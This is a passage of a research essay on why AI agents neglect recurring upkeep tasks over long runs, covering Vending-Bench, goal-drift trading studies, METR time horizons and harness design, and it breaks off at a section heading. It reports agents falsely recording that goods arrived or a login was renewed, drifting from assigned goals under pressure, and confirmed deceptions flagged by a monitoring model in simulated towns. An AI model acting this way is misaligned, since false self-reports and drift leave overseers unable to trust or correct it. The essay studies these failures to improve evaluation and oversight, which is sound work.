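| Vending-Bench, Sonnet's shortest run | Check storage, fill the machine | A false belief that goods had arrived | Lacked the information | Yes, with $476 left |
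| Vendo | Order conference supplies | False notes that it had the items | Lacked the information | Yes, the night before |
| AI Village | Use a Twitter account | Nothing, once the memory file omitted it | Lacked the information | Yes, by searching old records |
| Ash | Keep its mail checker running | Apparently nothing | Lacked the information | Yes, soon after a complaint |
| Yue's inbox | Wait for approval | An instruction given once | Unresolved: lost the instruction or ignored it | Only partly |

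In the first four rows of the table, the harness put the relevant figures into every prompt and the agents still failed, so memory loss can't explain all the cases. Most of the agents could have recovered, often with one or two tool calls, so an explanation has to cover why agents don't return to a chore as well as why they first neglect it. The table can't show how common each kind of failure is, because people mostly publish the runs that went wrong.

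### Information that does not come back

Agents tend not to notice when they have lost information. An agent whose memory file no longer mentions its Twitter account has no reason to search for one. Kozobarich observed that agents in the AI Village often catch their mistakes within a session, because they can compare what they see with their action log. An agent that starts a later session with only a summary cannot make that comparison.

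In a milder version of the problem, the instruction is still in the context window but lies tens of thousands of tokens back. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether this distance alone does harm. Their agents managed a share portfolio to meet a goal given at the start, and many strayed from it after a long first phase. When the researchers replaced that phase with an equally long message repeating a single token, the agents strayed much less, and making the message longer had little effect. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to keep shares it should have sold did not improve in the same way.

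Distance from an instruction therefore seems to do little damage by itself, at least when the text in between is meaningless. But the instruction stayed in the context window throughout, so this experiment doesn't test compaction. A proper test would run two copies of an agent from the same log, one with the chore in its summary and one without. When Vending-Bench compared memory sizes, GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory, so it's doubtful that simply keeping more text would help.

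The usual remedy is to have agents write more down, but this helps only if they read what was written. Kozobarich points out that notes in *TerraLingua* made information last when later agents read, changed and recombined them, while unused notes did little to preserve it.

Lost information explains the Twitter account well, probably explains Ash's broken mail checker, and may explain Yue's inbox. It cannot explain the failures in *BioBlue*, where the models received the current numbers at each step.

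### Information that is present but loses out

In psychology, prospective memory means remembering to do something later, such as taking a pill after dinner. People forget more often when they are busy, and *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. Each of the 90 test prompts combined a writing task with a formatting rule that software can check, such as using only capital letters, avoiding commas or ending with an exact phrase. Mittal then added more work, such as maths problems, and measured how often the models still followed the rule.

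| Prompt | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing task and rule | 86.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| One maths problem added | 83.6% | 78.5% | 81.9% |
| Five maths problems added | 66.7% | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| Rule under a heading, five maths problems, reminder at the end | 92.6% | 100% | 98.1% |

Compliance depended heavily on the type of rule. With one maths problem added, compliance with the rule to end on an exact phrase fell by 50 percentage points for DeepSeek and 17 for each of the other models. Compliance with bans on certain words did not fall. Mittal explains that a model can apply a ban at every word it writes, whereas a closing phrase is due at a single moment, hundreds of tokens after the instruction. Most upkeep tasks resemble the closing phrase, because nothing in the work itself prompts the agent to do them when they are due.

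However, the experiment probably exaggerates the forgetting. If a model ended its essay with the right phrase and then answered the maths problem underneath, the software would count this as a failure, even though the model had followed the rule for the essay. The experiment also used only six prompts for each type of rule.

The reminder comparison also changed more than one thing. The version with the reminder kept the formatting rule but dropped the original writing task, so the model had less to do. That may be why it complied more often than when it had the writing task and the rule but no reminder. A reminder close to where the model has to act probably helps, but these figures don't separate its effect from that of the lighter workload.

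Following a rule also made the model worse at its main work. Its accuracy on a single maths problem was 3 to 11 points lower when it also had to follow a formatting rule, even with the reminder. The paper's most striking figure, a fall from 93% to 27% for o4-mini, compares one problem without a rule to three problems with one, so it combines the effect of the rule with the effect of adding problems.

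*TriggerBench* (2026) comes closer to testing upkeep, because it measures whether a model recalls something relevant on its own when a later situation calls for it. Some versions of each scenario add distracting tasks at that moment, and others contain nothing to recall, to check for false alarms. Models did noticeably worse with the distracting tasks, and they also struggled when the scenario only implied what they should keep in mind. Strong reasoning models recalled more, but some tended to remind the user whether or not there was a reason.

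The conversations in both studies were far shorter than a week in a simulated town. The results fit the creative version of *TerraLingua* well. They also fit the residents of Emergence AI's towns, whose prompts contained many aims besides keeping up their energy. They don't fit Ash, who apparently had no reminder for other work to crowd out.

### Copying earlier mistakes

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suspected that their models in *BioBlue* were copying their own recent actions, but did not test this. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment that does. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a list of common words. In each turn it receives one word and has to update a running total:

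new total = old total + number for this word

The dictionary stays in the prompt, so the task needs no outside knowledge or planning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its attempts when it had to answer without reasoning first.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying an early mistake forward did not lower the score. The models were getting worse at the addition or the lookup.

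To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. They kept the length of the history the same, so any difference in accuracy had to come from its content. At turn 100, models were less accurate the more wrong answers their history contained. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that increasing model size largely solves the problem of long inputs. But even these models got worse when the history contained errors.

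Reasoning before each answer did solve the problem in this task. With thinking mode switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to solve the task rather than continue the text. Another is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, so they started each turn's reasoning from scratch.

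This cure probably does not extend to upkeep. OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, yet in Vending-Bench it still got stuck writing about a tool call instead of making it. In the running-total task, the model can work out the right next step from the dictionary and the previous total. But when an agent has a false record of a delivery, it cannot work out what is in the storage room by reasoning alone. It has to check with a tool call, and reasoning helps only if it leads to that call.

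Sinha and colleagues also searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for cases where earlier errors seemed to cause later ones. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failed runs on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated web shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. They acknowledge that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

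The researchers tried two remedies on models that did not use a thinking mode. The first was a sliding window, which shows the model only its most recent turns. Performance improved as the window shrank. A short window would suit recharging, since a resident needs only the rules and its current energy, balance and location, but it would be risky for an agent that needs a supplier's address from three weeks ago. The second remedy was an instruction to check earlier results before each turn. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows and performance collapsed sooner. The instruction barely helped Qwen3's thinking models, which often made mistakes in the check itself.

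Copying fits the failed Vending-Bench runs, which contain long strings of complaints. It fits less well when an agent simply neglects a task such as recharging, because its history then contains no wrong answer to copy, only a record of doing other things. This experiment did not test whether one omission leads to another.

### Aims that drift

An agent drifts when it gradually changes what it pursues without being told to. Arike and colleagues measured drift in their trading simulation, using four models from 2024 and 20 runs per setting. The agent managed money for a fictional firm and had to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails from stakeholders urging it towards the other goal, but no order to switch. Agents with a plain prompt and profit as their goal drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1.

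A firmer prompt that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" significantly reduced drift in all cases. The emails worked best when they appealed to the agent's tendency to be helpful, such as by describing struggling pensioners' funds. Similarly, in Project Vend, the shopkeeper agent decided to end discounts but gave in to customers again within days.

The second setting is more relevant to upkeep. The agent first had to pursue profit as a temporary step, then return to cutting emissions. Its instructions explicitly included selling the high-emission shares it had bought in the meantime. Arike and colleagues scored wrong purchases and failures to sell separately, with the second score defined as

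failure to sell = share of old holdings at the end − the same share in a baseline run

If an agent ended with 30% of its portfolio in high-emission shares and the baseline run ended with 5%, the agent would score 0.25. Across the models and conditions, failures to sell were larger than wrong purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost no wrong shares when it was not under pressure, but it kept more of the old ones as the first phase got longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought a wrong share in 240 runs, and it left only a few unsold in the hardest conditions.

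The researchers suggest that models may share a human tendency to favour action over inaction. The difference could also come from reminders, because the simulation repeatedly reminded agents to invest their budget, but the paper describes no repeated reminder to sell. An agent could therefore invest each quarter's new money correctly while neglecting the shares it already held. Similarly, an assistant can keep writing a report while its login expires.

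In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. When the only pressure came from emails and news, every model except the old GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Switching back from a temporary goal was harder. Newer models consistently recognised when to return to the original goal, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble making the switch. Models that took over a run after such a switch typically put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones.

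Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt explicitly required agents to use their whole budget. But an agent that identifies the right goal and buys the right shares has hardly changed its aim, even if it has left part of its task undone. In the 2025 study, researchers asked each agent at the end to state its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. Drift in the full sense therefore occurred mainly in weaker models, and some of what these experiments measured in stronger ones is better described as neglect.

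To see what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the agent's actions in the first phase with random strings but kept the messages it had received. Agents strayed more when this record was longer, which suggests they were matching a pattern in the context. Most of the correlations with the original results were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

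### A long path to a simple action

Recharging in Emergence AI's towns takes only two tool calls, but residents have to work out for themselves which two. Akkil and colleagues also tell residents to make one call at a time, so walking home and recharging are separate decisions.

In the running-total experiment, models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them than when they had to do both. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably process more than six words in one turn. With reasoning, GPT-5 could process 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 could process 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could process 120.

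A capable reasoning model can therefore easily make two tool calls if it has the plan. The experiment supplied the plan, but residents had to work it out from more than 120 tools. If these steps were the problem in the GPT-5-mini town, residents probably had more trouble finding them than carrying them out.

Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which an agent sets the order of patients in an emergency room queue. Most models recovered from a bad start better there than in the trading simulation. The researchers suspect that having fewer tools and actions to choose from helped, but the runs also differed in length and goals. Masumori and Ikegami's comparison of listed coordinates with a text map is stronger evidence because they changed only how the prompt presented the surroundings.

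Shortening the path is therefore a promising countermeasure. A developer could put the full instruction next to the warning, or offer one tool that both walks the agent home and recharges it. But a long path cannot explain Sonnet's failure in Vending-Bench, where the model could have checked the storage room again with one call.

### Upkeep that depends on others

In Emergence AI's towns, a resident without credits needed its neighbours' votes to get a grant. The constitution required residents to vote, but the software did not enforce this. In the sustainability game by Bertolotti and colleagues, the agents that restored the biosphere similarly depended on their neighbours.

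Agents also stop working because other agents do. Kozobarich describes agents in the AI Village wrapping up for the day after one of them announces that it is doing so. When agents share a chat, one stopping early can lead others to neglect their chores.

A shared log also makes an agent dependent on the record its predecessor left. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps, then had a newer model continue the run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had stayed on course when they ran alone, but here they continued GPT-4o mini's drift and generally made it worse. Reasoning models resisted the drift better. In the emergency room simulation, only Qwen3-235B had a notable problem.

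The earlier study had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each continue a log by the other. GPT-4o mini strayed less when it continued Sonnet's log, and Sonnet made some wrong purchases only when it continued GPT-4o mini's. The differences were usually not significant. Still, a company that uses a cheap model at night and a better one by day should not assume that the better one will correct the cheap one's mistakes.

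An agent whose upkeep depends on another party needs a fallback in case that party doesn't respond, such as a second supplier or a person to alert before the deadline. None of these experiments compared agents with and without a fallback. Mira, in the Grok town, had the money to recharge without anybody's help, so dependence on others can't explain Mira's case.

### What training might reward

Models may also neglect upkeep because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward based on the result. If most tasks are short, start from a clean state and end when the work is done, the model is rarely penalised for letting something lapse a week later, so it could learn to finish work without learning to maintain it.

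This is a hypothesis that none of the studies above tests. Some of the evidence even points to a benefit from such training, since Sinha and colleagues think reinforcement learning may have stopped Qwen3's thinking models from copying their own errors. Menon and colleagues suspect that models may abandon their original instructions because training makes them try to be as helpful as possible to whoever wrote to them last.

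A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on equally long tasks, include something that needs regular upkeep in only one copy's tasks, and then compare the two in a new environment. Comparing existing models can't replace this, because GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash differ in far more than the length of their training tasks.

### What remains possible in the GPT-5-mini town

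The behavior of the residents in the GPT-5-mini town is the hardest to explain by memory alone, because every prompt included their energy level and the warning.

Goal drift is unlikely to explain why the residents neglected recharging. Nobody is known to have pressed them to stop, and they had competing goals from the first day. GPT-5-mini was also one of two models that followed the original instructions in every run when Menon and colleagues added a message with the opposite goal. It did less well after pursuing a temporary goal for a long time, and in that setting only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered from another model's mistakes. But these tests lasted dozens of steps, while the residents probably took thousands of actions.

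The GPT-5-mini residents may have copied their own earlier behaviour, but this is less likely than for the Grok residents because GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, and reasoning removed the effect in the running-total task. Copying is still possible because the town's harness included summaries of past experiences and recent conversations, which gave residents some of their own history to imitate.

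That leaves three stronger explanations. The residents may have put other activities ahead of recharging, failed to work out how to do it, or run out of credits because nobody voted for their pitches. The first two could easily have combined, since a vague need is easier to postpone than a specific action. When Akkil and colleagues define the survival measure in general terms, they attribute low survival to poor resource management, poor cooperation or both, which leaves all three explanations open.

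The trading simulation gives some support to the explanation that the instructions are unclear. When GPT-5-mini took over a drifting run with a prompt that named its goal but did not say that the available budget included shares already held, it did not follow the goal perfectly. When the prompt included that detail, it consistently did. Wording affected GPT-5-mini more than any other model tested. The town's energy warning has a similar gap, although the emergency block may have filled it. The trading simulation is also only indirect evidence about the town.

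If the residents instead kept recharging until their credits ran out, their deaths are weaker evidence of whether GPT-5-mini can keep up a chore. Their credit balances at death would help to show whether this happened.

### What the harness can do

A harness can keep track of a recurring task without relying on the model's memory. For an assistant whose archive login lasts seven days, a timer could work like this:

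1. Before each call to the model, the harness compares the clock with a list of due dates.
2. When the login is about to expire, it adds a line at the end of the prompt with the action, the tool and the deadline.
3. It removes the line only after the renewal tool reports success.
4. If the login is still close to expiring some hours later, the harness renews it itself or alerts a person.

The second step supplies missing information and may help when other work distracts the agent. The third matters because an agent may write that it has renewed the login when it hasn't. The fourth protects the project even if the model ignores the reminder, but automatic renewal fails if the card is declined.

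Agents often don't set such timers themselves. OpenClaw's agents, for example, rarely added tasks to their checklists unless an owner told them to. An agent that neglects a chore may also neglect to schedule it, so developers should set the timer where possible. The AI Village's automatic reminder for idle agents works this way, but Kozobarich doesn't compare agents with and without it.

At the end of a session, the agent can write a progress file that lists what it has done, what remains and what it should do next. The harness then puts this file into the next session's prompt. This can prevent repeated work and unfinished tasks if the file is short and accurate. To make false entries less likely, the harness can tick off items itself when a test passes or a tool returns a receipt, and keep the agent's own claims in a separate list.

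A checklist tied to an event can work even without a timer, as with the required checks before each quote in Project Vend. For other chores, a developer could make the agent go through a list at the start of each day.

Kozobarich reports that companies are also building systems in which a separate model reviews memories between sessions or grades results. This makes sense because a fresh model has not spent weeks reading its own mistakes. But the separate model needs better evidence than the agent's account. She describes an episode from *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents relied on the same possibly compromised sign of a person's identity and took their agreement as confirmation. Their conclusion was right, but their method could just as easily have failed.

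Emergence World contains a fairly large test of such a checker, although the test was designed to measure deception. A Gemini model flagged 81 actions across the five towns as deceptive, and Akkil and colleagues compared each with the software's records. They confirmed 39 as deceptions and set aside 11 as openly declared experiments. Fourteen were false alarms, including true complaints about theft and arson, and they could not verify the other 17. They could sort these cases only because the software kept independent records.

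The checker also needed upkeep. It read actions in batches of 50, and when a request to the model failed, the software recorded the entire batch as harmless. This happened to nine batches, a small share of the more than 70,000 actions. But a supervisor that reports "no problem" when it has stopped working is especially dangerous for upkeep, so missing checks should raise an alarm.

An official agent can also create a false record. The towns' administrator, a language-model agent, carries out approved proposals, including the one for the missing resident Lux. A simple program that looked for Lux in the list of residents would have caught the error. Such a program is better than another model at checking questions like that.

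### Better harnesses or better models

One argument for better harnesses is that the same model sometimes did better when its setup changed. GPT-5-mini followed its trading goal once the prompt was explicit, and smaller context windows helped models without a thinking mode keep a running total. Software can also carry out a fixed routine even if the agent forgets it.

The argument that better models would help rests on comparisons between models in the same harness. Residents running on Claude and Gemini lived for 15 days with the same instructions as those running on GPT-5-mini, and in the trading simulation, newer models resisted pressure that swayed older ones. Kozobarich expects better models to remove many basic failures but doubts that they will fix problems that arise between agents, such as archives that nobody reads or groups that trust their own consensus.

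Adding reminders also helps only up to a point. Mittal gave models up to five formatting rules at once and found that they became much less likely to follow all of them as the number of rules grew. If the same holds for upkeep, a harness that adds a reminder for each chore will eventually have so many that the model misses some. Developers would then do better to automate the routine chores and leave the model those that need a decision. Paying a fixed price to renew a login is easy to automate, but deciding whether a shop should reorder a product that has stopped selling is not.

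A harness also protects only the chores that someone foresaw. In an open-ended run, the agent constantly creates new ones by opening accounts, promising replies and starting programs. Developers can cover some of these with general rules, such as a ban on starting background processes without an end date. For the rest, the model has to notice that its own action has created a future obligation and give it some priority over the current task. Ash's two endless scripts created such an obligation. A test of whether models are learning to set priorities should therefore include chores that the agent creates for itself and that the prompt doesn't mention.

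## What long runs measure that short benchmarks miss

An agent that completes its daily upkeep task 98% of the time would score very well on almost any benchmark. If a single miss ends the run, its chance of lasting n days is 0.98^n, which is about 74% for 15 days and 0.06% for a year.

Most chores leave more slack than that. An energy gauge takes days to empty, and a shop can stay open for an evening without cola. If only three misses in a row are fatal, and each day carries an independent 2% chance of a miss, the chance that a fatal streak starts on a given day is about 0.02^3, or 8 in a million. About 99.7% of agents would then survive the year.

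This safety depends almost entirely on misses being independent. Suppose they cluster, so that an agent that missed yesterday has a 20% chance of missing again today, while the overall miss rate stays at 2%. About 79% of agents then survive the year. If the chance of a repeat is 50%, only about 40% do. In the worst case, an agent never does the chore again after its first miss. The slack then gives it two extra days, which raises its chance of lasting a year from 0.06% to 0.07%.

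Misses are likely to cluster in practice, because a lost note or a false record is usually still lost or false the next day. A short benchmark can't detect this clustering. A thousand separate one-day tests would produce about 20 misses, enough to estimate the 2% miss rate well. But the harness resets everything after each test, so nobody sees what the agent does the day after a miss, which its survival depends on.

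### What a time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the best-known source of figures on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in their successful attempts. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its success rate to task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

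A time horizon of 16 hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert 16 hours, not that it can run unattended for that long. Agents typically complete such tasks several times faster than people do. METR's measure also excludes upkeep, because it counts only coherent tasks that can't be trivially split up. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so renewing a login every day for a year would count as a one-minute task done 365 times.

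Time horizons are still somewhat relevant to long runs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced them, attributes their growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. In a typical multi-hour task, the agent debugs a complex system and each fix exposes a new problem, so a model with a long horizon must be good at recovering from errors it can see. But some problems in long runs, such as an expired login or an empty shelf, often produce no error until they have already caused damage.

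Time horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR added that model to its chart in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The main reason is that the suite contains too few tasks that the best models fail. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the time humans need for many of the longest tasks was guessed rather than measured. David Rein, also of METR, wrote in a post reproduced by Understanding AI, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Choices in the analysis also matter more for the longest horizons. In March, METR (2026)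 corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

METR has since published a new round of evaluations, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer. For example, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Longer tasks should fix the problem at the top of the scale, but even one that would take a person three months is a single task with a defined end.

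Some commentators think that time horizons overstate what agents can do even within a single task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Part of the gap between these figures and METR's arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster. Real work is also messier than a benchmark, especially over a long run.

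### A model with a constant failure rate

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of such results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The success rate on a task of length t is then

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

where H is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance at 16 hours has a 25% chance at 32. For a success rate of 80%, the model gives a length of 0.32 × H.

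| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon in Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 h | 5.2 h | 3 h 6 min |

The GPT-5 figures are METR's first measurements from August 2025, as relayed in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). For Mythos Preview, Naam gives 4 hours instead of 3 hours 6 minutes, still well below the prediction. In both cases the agents were less reliable on shorter tasks than they would be with a constant failure rate.

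The formula that METR uses avoids this error by fitting a separate slope, β, for each model. The length of task at which the model succeeds with probability p is

H × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The two Mythos Preview values imply a slope (β) of about 0.84. That would put Mythos Preview's 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, compared with about 14 minutes in Ord's model. This range matters for upkeep because a daily chore takes minutes and has to succeed nearly every time. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

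Extrapolating to such short tasks is also risky because difficulty may not rise steadily with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption when recalculating the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. A 4-minute task may therefore be almost as hard for an agent as a 20-minute one, although both formulas treat it as much easier.

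There is also evidence that an agent's failures depend more on the task than on how long it runs. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. If it failed at a constant rate, fewer than 7% of the tasks would show such uniform results over six attempts. Much of the variation must therefore come from differences between the tasks. This suggests testing each kind of task separately, because an agent with a good average may still fail at one kind every time.

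Neither formula can forecast a two-week run. Entering 14 days into Ord's model with H = 16 hours gives a success rate of 2^(−21), or about one in two million, yet all ten residents of the Claude town were alive after 15 days. This is a misuse of the model in two ways. It substitutes running time for the difficulty of a task, and it treats every failure as final. A resident who forgets to recharge on Monday can do so on Tuesday. When an agent can repair its lapses, a better description is

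share of time in order = time to a lapse / (time to a lapse + time to repair it)

If an agent keeps something in order for ten days on average before letting it lapse, and then takes half a day to repair it, that thing is in order about 95% of the time. If the repair takes ten days, that falls to 50%. A time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent goes before a lapse or how long it takes to repair one.

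### Errors that carry over

In bookkeeping, for example, old errors persist because each month opens with the previous month's closing balance. In AccountingBench, published by Penrose in 2025, language models kept a company's books month after month, and their errors accumulated.

An invented example shows why repair matters. An agent that keeps a company's books adds a new error of 1% each month, always in the same direction, and never corrects the old ones. After a year its books are off by 12%. A second agent also adds 1% a month but finds and removes half of the existing error each month, so its books are never off by more than 2%. A benchmark that tested twelve separate months, each with a correct opening balance, would score both agents at 99%.

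Penrose sells AI accounting software, so it benefits if general-purpose models look unreliable at accounting. Its test also used models from 2025, which are several generations old. The test is reasonable evidence that errors can accumulate this way, but it is a poor guide to how fast they would accumulate with a model from late 2026.

A newer test examines whether agents carry useful lessons forward. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays an obscure wilderness board game ten times, and only the last two games count. Notes are its only reliable way to keep specific information, since the harness compacts the context several times per game. Epoch AI, a research institute, also has each model play only two games, both scored. The comparison gives

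learning score = best score after eight practice games − best score without practice

In July 2026, the agents' learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative, so eight games of experience had no measurable benefit. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI had hired to audit the test, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 met five more of 21 objectives after practice in one setting, and other leading models met two or three more. Carrying information forward can therefore help agents as well as harm them, and the gains appeared within three months.

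The harness affects these scores too. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points better when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the limit of its context window, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points worse with the same change. An operator could make a long-running agent better or worse at its job by changing this setting alone. However, the game starts afresh each time, so EBR-bench measures how well an agent uses its notes rather than how well it maintains something that deteriorates.

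### What to record

A final score combines how often an agent misses a chore, how long it takes to recover and how lucky it was. Researchers who want to separate these need a few additional records:

| Measure | What to write down | What a final score hides |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first missed upkeep | Every due date and whether the agent acted in time | Whether it never did the chore or did it and stopped |
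| Recovery after a miss | Time until the chore is done again, if ever | Whether misses cluster |
| Spread between runs | The result of every run | A collapse inside a good average, as in Vending-Bench |
| Human interventions | Date, reason and what the person changed | Failures that somebody else repaired |
| State at the end | Reserves, unpaid obligations, running processes, false notes | Damage that has not yet surfaced |

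If an agent has done a daily chore for 15 days without a miss when the experiment stops, its time to first miss is "at least 15 days". Leaving such runs out of the average would make agents look worse than they are. But a clean record is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because an agent that misses 18% of its daily chores still has a 5% chance of getting through 15 days without a miss.

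The harness should collect all this without telling the agent, because asking about a chore would remind the agent to do it. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks, has a good method for this. Its software saves the agent's work at fixed intervals and scores each copy without showing the agent the result.

The state in which an agent leaves a system deserves more attention than it gets. Ash's two endless scripts were harmless on the day it started them, so an evaluation at the end of the task would have counted it as a success. A simple check is to leave the system running for another week after the agent stops and see what breaks.

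### Whether the first days predict the rest

Long runs would be much less necessary if a few days of data could predict the outcome. Akkil and colleagues report that the differences between their five towns were visible within the first week, and conclude that early warning is a "tractable target".

Their evidence for this is thin. The Grok town died out after about four days and the GPT-5-mini town within seven, so the first week already includes both outcomes. An observer would have had to predict the deaths by about day two or three. Crime, the measure that attracted the most attention, would have been a poor guide, because the GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes before everyone died. With five towns and many measures, it is also easy to find one after the fact that sorts the towns correctly by chance. A fair test would fix a measure and a threshold in advance, then apply them to new runs,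 such as the experiment's unpublished repeats or the announced second season.

The best candidate is probably the reserve that the agent needs in order to continue:

days left = current reserve / average net loss per day

Watching the reserves could have worked in Tran's society, if the agents did overspend steadily. It would not have worked in Sonnet's shortest Vending-Bench run, where the agent still had nearly all its money when it gave up over an unchecked delivery error. An operator would need to watch the reserves and any unresolved errors.

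*EdgeBench* makes a much stronger case for prediction, though of something else. Five models attempted 134 demanding tasks in areas such as software, science and formal mathematics, with three runs of 12 hours per task. The researchers averaged the scores over all the tasks and fitted the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the score the agent would eventually reach, t_mid is the time taken to reach half that score, and β is the steepness of the curve. With invented values of S_max = 60 points, t_mid = 4 hours and β = 1, the average score is 37 after 6.5 hours, 45 after 12 hours and 57 after 72 hours. When the researchers fitted the curve to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error of less than one point for every model.

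This result is impressive, but it doesn't show that early behaviour predicts neglect. The curve shows the best score so far, so it would stay level even if an agent ruined its work in the seventh hour. GPT-4o mini's worst trial in *BioBlue* would score almost perfectly by this method, because the model managed both numbers well at first.

The smooth curve also appears only in averages. Progress on single tasks included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and what *EdgeBench* calls "irregular regressions", and an operator with one agent sees only one task. The evidence for the longest runs is also limited, because the 72-hour runs covered only 18 tasks and two models, and the forecasting test covers less than a doubling of the running time. Since the software scored copies of the work at fixed intervals, the researchers could also plot the current score instead of the best one. That would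 show how often scores fall and whether the first hours give any warning of it.

### The case against long runs

Long runs are expensive, so researchers usually repeat them fewer times. Epoch AI cut its samples from ten to five per model to make room for other experiments. Longer runs also don't always reveal more. Epoch AI dropped runs of 18 games, partly because of the budget and partly because the additional games made little difference to the scores.

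Results from only a few runs are very uncertain. If an agent survives five runs out of five, its true survival rate could still be as low as 55%, because an agent with that rate would survive all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5). Doing the runs in parallel takes less time but doesn't reduce the cost.

Technical faults are also harder to handle in long runs. The roughly 1,000 runs of a METR evaluation should take about a day, but they typically take at least one or two weeks, in part because the infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing. Researchers can restart a two-hour task, but a fault on the ninth day of a 15-day run either spoils the run or remains in its results. In *EdgeBench*, the service that supplied GPT-5.4 became less available in the second half of the experiment, which may explain why that model deviated from its forecast. Someone who saw only the scores might attribute the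 deviation to the agent itself.

Long tests are also harder because models get replaced and withdrawn. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available. Claude Opus 4.5 had a successor within three months, so many users would have stopped using it before a six-month test finished. If the test gave an odd result, researchers might be unable to repeat it later.

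Finally, the outcome can depend on an artificial rule. GPT-6 Astra's scores in EBR-bench rose sharply when it made full use of a card that let it bypass much of the game's travel and fatigue management, the closest thing in the game to upkeep. Epoch AI considered this legitimate, and the best human player had done the same, but Epoch AI banned the card in September to measure broader learning. In Emergence AI's towns, residents could recharge only at home, and that rule may have had a similarly large effect in the opposite direction.

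Short benchmarks have artificial rules too, and METR's trouble at the top of its scale shows that they eventually stop being informative. But the objections about cost and repeats are strong enough to make long runs a poor way to rank models. Long runs are better for finding failures nobody thought to test for, such as an agent collecting 15 credits and never recharging. Once researchers know about a failure, they can often count how often it happens more cheaply.

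### Starting late or speeding up the clock

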